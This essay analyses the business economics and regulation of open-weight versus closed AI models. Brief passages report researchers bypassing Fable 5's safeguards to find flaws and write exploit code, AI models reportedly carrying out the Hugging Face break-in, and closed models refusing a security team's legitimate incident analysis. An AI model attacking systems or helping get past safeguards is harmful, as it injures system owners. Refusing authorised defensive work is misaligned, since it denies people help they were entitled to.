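Many business tasks are easy enough for a cheaper open-weight model to handle. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building tool, compares using frontier models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The software company DevRev found that open and frontier models were almost equally accurate on its own benchmark of office tasks.

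Some large users have begun moving work to open-weight models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* report, the dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July its spending was running at $10 million a year, and it has since moved some ordinary users' requests to open-weight models. The telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. If AT&T paid OpenRouter's average prices, moving another 30% of its tokens would save it about $2 million a year. The saving would be larger if its work involves more new text and less stored text than OpenRouter's.

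It is harder to tell whether competition from open models has made closed ones cheaper. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average on Vercel's service fell by 23.2% in August, when open models first handled more than half of the tokens. But an average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models or reuse more stored text, even if no seller cuts its prices.

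### When self-hosting is cheaper

A company that hosts a model itself pays a fixed amount for machines, however much it uses them. Self-hosting becomes cheaper than a paid service above a break-even volume:

V = F / (p − c)

V is the number of tokens per month, in millions. F is the monthly fixed cost of self-hosting, p is the service's price per million tokens, and c is the company's own running cost per million. If the company owns its chips, c is mostly electricity. If it rents them, the rent usually includes power, so c is close to zero.

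This table applies the formula to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on one chip, and to Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64. It uses an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour and the average prices estimated from OpenRouter's data.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 64 |
| Monthly rent | $1,460 | $93,000 |
| Break-even against the average hosted open model ($0.07) | 21 billion tokens a month | 1.3 trillion tokens a month |
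| Break-even against the average closed model ($0.49) | 3 billion tokens a month | 190 billion tokens a month |

A company would need about as much traffic as AT&T has in total to save money by running K3 itself instead of paying a host $0.07. Hosts probably charge more than the average for a model as large as K3 and less for gpt-oss, so the traffic actually needed to break even would be lower for K3 and higher for gpt-oss.

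The machines must also be able to process that many tokens. For K3, 1.3 trillion a month is about 500,000 per second around the clock. That might take more than 64 chips, which would raise F and the break-even volume. Most businesses are also busiest during working hours and leave their machines idle at night. A host can fill that idle time with other customers' requests, which is a large part of why it can charge so little.

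Staff costs matter most for small models. If an engineer spends half of their time on gpt-oss, at an assumed $8,000 a month, the monthly fixed cost rises from $1,460 to $9,460. The break-even point against a hosted open model then rises from 21 billion to 135 billion tokens a month, which is probably more than one chip could handle. The same staff cost would add only 9% to the cost of K3, though a 64-chip system would need more of an engineer's time.

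Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that for many simpler tasks, owning hardware becomes cheaper than paying per token sooner than people assume. The calculation supports this when the alternative is a closed model. However, few companies have enough traffic to save money by running an open model themselves rather than paying a host for the same model. Brookings also expects open models to cost less over the long term than continually paying closed providers, but a company can get much of that saving by using a host.

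### Dependence on one vendor

Switching from one model to another takes work even when their interfaces are similar. Staff have to rewrite instructions they tuned to the old model, connect the new one to other software and repeat their tests. Agents add to this work because a small change in behaviour at one step can affect many later ones. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that signed the July letter, found in a survey of large companies that switching costs were rising.

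Moving from one open-weight model to another, such as from Kimi to DeepSeek, takes the same kind of work as moving from Claude to GPT. But a company using an open-weight model can change hosts and keep the same model, or keep using an old model for as long as it has somewhere to run it. A customer of a closed model needs the developer's consent to do either.

When DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August 2026, its customers could look for another host with the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models. The increase made output between 2.3 and 4.6 times as expensive, and Mozilla describes it as the first such rise for an open model.

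Closed developers also change what a subscription includes. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after 7 July and charge for it separately, but by 12 July it had postponed the change more than once (Willison, 2026). The delays saved subscribers money but made it hard for them to budget.

Developers and hosts regularly retire models. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, offers models from several companies. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models on 1 September, which gave most customers a month to test replacements. In September, GitHub gave similar notice for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model. Customers who use an open-weight model only through a service can lose access to it too, but they can switch to another host or download the weights.

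The simplest protection is to use several suppliers. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, cites an a16z finding that 37% of large companies already ran five or more models. Falconer, who works for the software company Confluent, thinks the greater danger is becoming so tied to one provider that leaving is impractical, whether its models are open or closed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

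The clearest recent case of lost access began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic received the US government's export order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disabled both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day.

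The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal interrupted customers' work without keeping that ability from attackers.

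The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but the company gave no date for its return to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. A new filter on Fable 5 blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests.

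Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that customers complained, especially in cybersecurity and technology. But the immediate damage was probably small. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that few organisations could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's other models all stayed available. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do more harm.

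The technology research firm Gartner advises companies to choose a replacement model for each task in advance rather than accept the vendor's automatic substitute. People may have to take over tasks that need the best model. Forrester's *Total Recall* puts more blame on customers' reliance on a single supplier than on the government, and advises customers to explore local models and suppliers in other regions.

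Most customers could have got through June by switching to another closed model. An open model would have been more useful if the government had restricted several American developers at once, or if a foreign company had lost access to all of them. Even then, a company would have needed the weights and suitable machines beforehand, and would have had to accept a weaker model, since Kimi K3 did not come out until July.

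### Control of data and adaptation

Self-hosting keeps a company's prompts and documents on its own systems, which matters most where rules or contracts forbid sending data to an outside service. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, uses closed models for much of its general analysis and drafting, and open ones for work where data can't leave its environment. The firm's examples are legally privileged material and work that needs a record for a court or regulator. With open weights, the firm can also rerun an analysis later on exactly the same model.

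A company that sends its data to a host does not get this protection, even if the model is open, because the host sees the prompts as a closed provider would and the company has to rely on the contract. Closed providers often have better contracts, which Mozilla notes commonly include security audits, terms for US health data and a promise not to retain what customers send. But a provider can change its terms for a new model. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

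Local models also avoid the delay of sending data to a distant server and back. According to Brookings, the delay can be a few tens of milliseconds, which hardly matters in an office but is too long for a self-driving car or a rescue drone. Local models also keep working when the network fails.

Fine-tuning can make a cheaper model good enough for a particular job. 凤凰网 reports that open models tuned on a company's own data match or beat closed ones on some tasks. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning too, but the customer can't take the tuned model elsewhere and may lose it when the developer retires the original. With open weights, the company keeps the tuned model, although it has to repeat the tuning to move to a newer one.

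### Hugging Face's incident response

Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026 shows the value of having a model ready to run. The attack began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run hostile code. The attacker then collected passwords and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know who was responsible. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the attack (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

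According to Brookings, the closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyse the attack. Hugging Face used a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords left its systems. It advises other companies to vet a capable model for such work before they need it.

Hugging Face is an unusual example because its business is hosting open models, it signed the July letter, and it already had the necessary staff and hardware. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified security teams, which Mishcon de Reya recommends. The firm believes that until they do, running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do some authorised security work, such as reproducing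 an attack on a client's system.

### How many companies use open models

Estimates of adoption range from 6% to 79% because they count different things.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | Developers adding AI to software who use open models | 79% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Share of tokens | 78% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | Share of tokens | 56% |
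| Databricks, November 2026 | Share of tokens | 30.9% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Enterprise customers with an open model in production | About 1 in 8 |
| Ramp, July 2026 | AI-buying businesses that pay for model-serving platforms | 6.1% |

Token shares exaggerate how widespread open models are, because a few heavy users can produce most of the traffic. In June 2026 open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Databricks serves larger organisations than many of OpenRouter's users, and its open share is lower but rising fast, at 7.3% in July, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

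The lowest figure comes from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers buy. In January, 4.5% of those businesses paid platforms that host open and Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). This measure would miss a company that reaches an open model through a large cloud provider or runs one itself.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers. Of those who use open models, 51% have them in production, compared with 63% of those who use closed models. That means about 40% of all the developers surveyed run an open model in production and about 45% run a closed one. Half of the developers use both kinds.

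Companies mainly use open models for frequent, routine work. DevRev's chief executive gives the example of answering questions from customers and employees. On Vercel's service, DeepSeek's growth in July came largely from personal assistants. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheaper version of its main model, handled the most tokens there, nearly a fifth of the total. Companies also use the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which Databricks says its customers run.

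None of these sources measures how many companies host models themselves. The token figures come from services that route or host requests, so they leave out models that companies run on their own machines. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open models were still far from standard in large companies, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. Several executives told Kulp they were still experimenting. Self-hosting is probably less common than open-model use as a whole, since it takes more money and skill.

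### What companies take on in return

In the survey by SlashData and Mozilla, developers named the problems they had with open models:

| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty of fine-tuning | 18% |
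| Poor model performance | 17% |
| No major problem | 12% |

Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those still using them. The two groups worried about cost and compliance equally often, but those who had left complained more about running the models. Larger budgets don't seem to solve this. Closed models reach production at 54% of small businesses and 73% of large enterprises, while open models stay between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that better tools would help more than better models. The gap at large companies may also reflect greater caution about licences and Chinese suppliers.

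A company that hosts a model has to supply its own monitoring and filters, control who can use the model, and patch the software around it. In the attack on Hugging Face, a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the surrounding software that processed data. A business with less experience running AI systems could easily leave a similar flaw unfixed.

A company using an open model is also in a weaker legal position. Many providers of closed models promise to cover certain claims against their customers, such as copyright claims over a model's output. Cooley warns that a company running its own open model may have no such protection, including for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. A hosting firm may offer some protection by contract. Licences can also restrict what a company does with the model, as Kimi K3's does for businesses that sell access to it. A few require anyone who adapts the model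 to publish the result on the same terms, which would not suit a company that wants to keep its version secret.

A company that downloads an altered copy of an open-weight model from an intermediary may not know who changed it or which licences apply. Cooley recommends checking the history of the weights and whether the developer is subject to trade restrictions. The second check matters because most of the leading open models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Cooley advises care with foreign models but does not rule out using them.

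Companies may also come to depend on the firms that distribute open models. Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September 2026, and Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August, according to Gillin. A company that has saved the weights can keep using them if either service changes its terms, but it would have to find another source for updates and new models.

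## Whether exempting weaker models preserves those gains

Supporters of mandatory testing usually answer worries about cost and vendor dependence by proposing to exempt weaker models. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in a July 2026 post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He agreed with the industry letter that open weights give customers greater control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

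Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. An alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. He cites recent industry proposals to test the most capable models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He does not give a threshold or name the proposals in the post.

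### The industry proposals

The closest match in wording is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published about two weeks earlier. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

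Hassabis would exempt "any non-frontier models, say from startups or academia". The exemption depends on the model's scores, so a start-up that builds a frontier model wouldn't qualify. He would include open models because he predicts, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that today's cyber capabilities, along with more serious biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models within 18 months.

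In June, Amodei's company had published a different plan (Anthropic, 2026), which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that few companies are that large. The June plan would exempt a small company with a very capable model, but the rule in Amodei's July post would cover it. Anthropic acknowledges in the June plan that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

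OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would assign the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^25 FLOP, from a large developer | "The most capable", with no figure | Above set benchmark scores |
| Tester | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI | A standards body paid for mostly by industry |
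| After a bad result | Options include fines and a ban on further releases | The developer publishes the findings and decides | No deployment in the US, once the review is mandatory |
| Updating the threshold | Review at least once a year | Not specified | Regular updates |

### Pass, failure, delay and non-submission

If a covered model passes, its developer can publish the weights, and companies get all the benefits of an open model, only somewhat later. They miss out on those benefits if the model fails, if the verdict comes too late to be useful, or if the developer never submits the model.

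Failing an assessment affects open models more than closed ones of the same ability. Anthropic's June plan calls for assessing a model as deployed, including its active safeguards, and OpenAI also wants officials to assess the deployed system. A model might therefore pass as a hosted service even if it would fail as a download. Customers would keep access to its capability, perhaps at the same low price, but could no longer choose a host or run the model themselves.

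How much a delay matters depends on how fast other models improve. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same level. A 30-day review would have increased that gap to 94 days, and a six-month wait for a licence would have increased it to about eight months.

A developer may not submit a model because it expects testing to cost more than publication is worth, or because it is foreign and publishes without asking. In the mandatory phase of Hassabis's plan, American companies could not lawfully deploy an unsubmitted model, but anyone could still download it, so the rule would stop honest businesses from using it but not criminals. Amodei argues against a ban on Chinese models on much the same grounds, and he concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. Under OpenAI's milder blueprint,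 federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised evaluation and would not buy products that rely on them for sensitive work, but private companies could keep using them.

Nobody knows yet how common each outcome would be. OpenAI's gpt-oss passed the company's own worst-case test, and Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro before releasing it, but neither company was facing a legal verdict.

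### Which gains an exempt model can provide

Even if companies could never download a covered model, they would still have the exempt ones. These would preserve some of the gains better than others.

Exempting weaker models preserves lower cost better than the other gains, because much business work is routine. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) rated Z.AI's GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on a test of real-world work tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 1,524 on a scale that sets human performance at 1,000. By the usual rating formula, graders would prefer its work to the human baseline about 95% of the time, though the graders here were AI models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks justify. They built their benchmark around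 fields where a stronger model is most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and left out government and real estate.

A model with a good average score can still do poorly on some kinds of work. GLM-5.2 completed only 27% of the tasks on a banking test for AI agents, so a bank could not assume that an exempt model would handle even work that sounds ordinary.

Control of data depends on where a model runs, so an exempt model on a law firm's own machines protects privileged documents as well as a frontier model would. But if the job is beyond the exempt model, the firm must accept poorer work or send the documents to someone else. The exemption is least useful for security work. Companies that do this work most need a local model because closed services often refuse it, but a model good enough for it has the skill that a cyber threshold measures.

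Companies can also adapt an exempt model freely, but tuning can push it above the threshold, particularly if a security company trains it on hacking. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear rules on when a later version needs a new evaluation. Without them, a company that tunes an exempt model could unexpectedly become the developer of a covered one.

Any model that a company has saved and can run protects it if a supplier withdraws access to another. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and presented the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. The model was well behind the best closed models by then, so an exempt model can do demanding work in an emergency, although a threshold based on hacking skill might still have covered GLM-5.2.

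Bargaining power is the gain most at risk. A customer can threaten to leave a closed vendor only if another model does the job about as well. An exempt model is good enough for routine work, but the hardest work requires an open model near the frontier or a second closed vendor, and switching to a second vendor leaves the customer just as dependent on someone else's service.

### Kimi K3 and a threshold of 55

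The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores on several kinds of task. Its July 2026 results allow a rough calculation for a hypothetical rule covering every model that scores 55 or more. This rule is only an illustration, because the index measures general usefulness and a real rule would more likely measure dangerous skills. The costs per task are those Artificial Analysis (2026) published that month.

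| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task | Status at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 | Covered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 | Covered |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 | Covered |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 | Exempt |

If K3 passes, companies can download a model three points behind the best closed model. If it doesn't, the best model they can download is nine points behind, though it costs about a third as much per task as K3.

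Consider a company with 100,000 tasks a month. Assume that GLM-5.2 can handle 80,000 of them, that 15,000 need a model at least as good as K3, and that 5,000 need Fable 5. With all three models, the bill is:

80,000 × $0.32 + 15,000 × $0.94 + 5,000 × $2.75 = $53,450

Without K3, the company can give the middle group to GPT-5.6 Sol, which raises the bill by about 3%, to $54,950. Using Fable 5 for everything would cost $275,000. On these assumptions, the exempt model and competition between closed developers preserve almost all of the saving.

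The result changes if the 15,000 tasks involve data that cannot leave the company's systems. The company then cannot replace K3 with Sol, and must use GLM-5.2, do the work by hand or leave it undone. Sol's price may also depend on K3. Both models appeared in July at similar prices, and OpenAI might have charged more for Sol if it had expected no open competitor. If Fable 5 were the only alternative, losing K3 would raise the monthly bill by about half, to $80,600.

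### The same calculation with current scores

The figure of 55 soon came to mean something different. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the leading models had nearly mastered and added harder tests, explaining that the frontier was moving too quickly to wait for the next full version. That version came out in late October with more new tests. On it, the best closed model scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a gap of 12 points, compared with 3 on the version just before it.

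If Congress had written a threshold of 55 into law in July and applied it to whichever version of the index was current, the law would have exempted every open-weight model tested in October without anyone deciding to loosen it. A rule that uses a public benchmark therefore has to name the version or convert the threshold each time the tests change.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, which keeps the same scale over time, to count the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro at 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

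Suppose the threshold on this scale is 330, which covers K3.1 Pro and exempts Ergo. If K3.1 Pro passes, companies can download a model about three months behind the best closed one. If it fails, they can still download Ergo or a slightly better model, at most six months behind. The failure would set them back by up to 84 days.

The setback varies by task. The October results show what companies would have had with and without K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released.

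| Test | Best closed model | Best open model with K3.1 Pro | Best open model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a project's maintainers would accept | 46% | 28% | 28% |
| Scientific research tasks on a computer | 63% | 34% | 13% |
| Whole index | 58 | 46 | 32 |

A company that wanted code for existing projects would have lost nothing, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was already the best open model for that work, but a research laboratory would have lost more than half of what open models could do for it. The remaining open models also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper closed model that scored 36 on the whole index. A company that cared only about price and quality might have bought Haiku instead.

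At release, most of the leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison were two to six months behind closed models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. These figures agree fairly well with the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks. Both count from the public release of closed models, so open-weight models are further behind what closed developers have in private.

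### How a threshold ages

A threshold that exempts good models today can exempt only old-fashioned ones in two years. The effect is easiest to see in months. Let g be the distance between the threshold and the best closed model when a regulator last set it, and t the time since then. If no covered model is published, the best open model that companies can get is behind by:

gap = g + t

Let g be six months, about Ergo's current position. If the regulator keeps restoring that distance, the gap depends on how often it does so.

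| Threshold | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every three months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Reset every year | 6 months | 18 months |
| Fixed for two years | 6 months | 30 months |

If covered models pass review, the threshold matters much less, because the gap is then the ordinary lag of open models plus the review time. With a three-month lag and a one-month review, companies are four months behind under any of these schedules. With a six-month queue, they are nine months behind, which equals the worst case under the quarterly threshold with every covered model withheld. As long as most models pass, a fast review therefore helps companies more than a generous exemption.

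Open models can quickly exceed a fixed threshold. By Raschka's dates, Llama 3.1 405B matched a closed model from May 2024, and R1 matched one from September of that year. A threshold set just above Llama's level in July 2024 would have applied to R1, released six months later.

A 30-month gap would hurt many companies less than its length suggests. A model that can answer customers' questions today will still be able to do so in 2028, probably for less money. About five weeks after Fable 5's release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of it at 38% of the cost. Better training also helps. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than its predecessor at the same size and a similar price per token, though it wrote about 65% more text per task, which offset part of the gain. These individual cases don't establish how fast costs are falling, but Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is also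 consistent with falling costs.

A fixed threshold therefore lets companies keep doing their current work at falling cost, but it keeps them from running newer kinds of work on their own machines. It also weakens their position with closed vendors as the quality gap grows. Resetting the threshold avoids these problems but reduces safety. Hassabis would update his benchmarks "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If the abilities he fears reach open models by early 2028, his standards body would have to choose between raising the threshold to keep pace and continuing to cover models with those abilities.

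### The regulatory cliff

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) argues against exempting cheap or low-compute models, because doing so creates a "regulatory cliff" at or near the frontier. Developers below the threshold have almost no obligations, while those just above it may be liable for what strangers do with their models and have no clear way to comply. Courts and agencies disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and the customs they might look to come mainly from closed developers, who can monitor their users and cut them off. The essay predicts that open developers will stay below the threshold, leaving businesses that need the best models to rent them from a few companies.

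Some arithmetic shows how a cliff changes a developer's choice. Suppose each extra point on an index is worth $1 million to a developer that publishes its weights, and that testing and delay together cost $7 million, as in the earlier example of Heron. Even a model that is certain to pass is worth submitting only if it beats the threshold by enough to cover the cost:

points above the threshold > cost of being covered / value of each point

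With a threshold of 55, the developer of a model that scores 57 does better to weaken it to just under 55 than to submit it. Submitting is the better choice only for models that score above 62, and any chance of failure raises that cutoff. The developer in this example would give up a small amount of ability, about two points, but developers would lose some ability on every model that scored between the threshold and the cutoff.

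The essay's claim that the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage is now outdated. GLM-5.3 has since turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and Moonshot's own tests show a large rise in hacking skill between K3 and K3.1 Pro. The essay's argument about incentives does not depend on that claim, though. A cliff discourages safe models as well as dangerous ones, because the developer pays for the test either way.

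The essay also opposes testing less than its title suggests. If governments must act, it accepts a duty to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a public institute and document the decision to publish. This is close to OpenAI's blueprint, and fairly close to Amodei's proposal if the power to block a release is removed. The main disagreement is over licences and open-ended liability.

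### Whether mandatory testing protects large companies

Mike Masnick agrees in Techdirt (2026) that safety testing is important, but he expects a legal requirement to become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. He argues that this would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, whatever Amodei intends. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics also speak of regulatory capture. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while start-ups and open developers would face "a much steeper climb".

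The exemption is the usual reply, and Mishcon de Reya considers it sincere. The firm calls a capability threshold with smaller developers exempt "the right structure", though it doesn't want AI companies to set the level on their own. The reply works for a university or a start-up with a modest model, but less well for the competitor that a closed developer has most reason to fear. In the July example, the threshold of 55 exempts GLM-5.2 but covers K3, the open model that came within three points of Anthropic's best at a third of the cost.

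Anthropic's June plan would be more lenient toward such a competitor if the company were small, because the plan exempts developers with modest revenue and research budgets. But a rule can't both spare small companies and cover every dangerous model, and the two Anthropic documents differ on which to prioritize.

Masnick's stronger objection is to Amodei's call for governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He argues that testing catches a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper rivals. This partly misses Amodei's reason, which is to keep authoritarian states from catching up with American AI, whether or not they publish the weights. But the effect matters more to companies than the purpose. Amodei himself says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is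 right, stopping it would leave the strongest Chinese open models further behind, and exempting models from testing would not make up for that.

Amodei's call for tighter limits on chip sales would have a similar effect if it worked. Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* doubt it would, and think it mainly encourages China to build its own chips. Either way, a company that relies on Kimi or GLM has to consider all three of Amodei's measures, since only one of them exempts weaker models.

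### Designs that soften the cliff

Lawmakers can make duties rise gradually with a model's score. Suppose compliance costs a developer nothing at a score of 50 and $500,000 more for each point above it. A model at 57 then costs $3.5 million to release instead of $7 million. Because each point is worth $1 million to the developer, weakening the model would lose more than it saves. But GLM-5.2, at 51, would no longer be exempt, and its developer would have to do $500,000 worth of testing. Lawmakers also can't make the release decision itself gradual, since a developer either publishes the weights or keeps them.

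An indexed threshold, which moves by a published formula as models improve, stops the exemption from shrinking but makes planning harder. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter, so a developer that needed nine months to build a model might see them change three times. A law could fix this by letting the developer use the higher of the thresholds in force at the start of training and at release. The law would then need an emergency power for a model that proved more dangerous than expected from its scores.

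OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI ran out of staff, computing power or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. This limits the delay and gives Congress a reason to fund the agency properly. It is reasonable for a closed model, which the developer can still correct after a late warning. With open weights, one missed deadline could leave an untested model permanently available. A safer version would allow release after a missed deadline only if the model had already passed a short screening test with its refusals removed.

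All three plans involve outside money for testing, but not all of them would lower a developer's bill. OpenAI wants grants for organisations that assess models. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of the companies they examine. Under Hassabis's plan, the AI laboratories would pay for both the new body and its tests (Fortune, 2026). The effect on an open-weight developer would depend on how the laboratories divide that bill. A flat fee of $3 million would be a serious expense for a start-up that gives its model away, though trivial for Google. A levy of 0.1% of AI revenue would cost a company earning $30 billion $30 million, and one earning $20 million $20,000.

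None of this removes the liability that the AI Frontiers essay criticizes. Under Anthropic's June plan, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour under state law, and OpenAI also opposes blanket protection. If developers had passed a worst-case test and honestly disclosed the results, Congress could protect them from claims over versions that others had retrained, though some victims might then go uncompensated.
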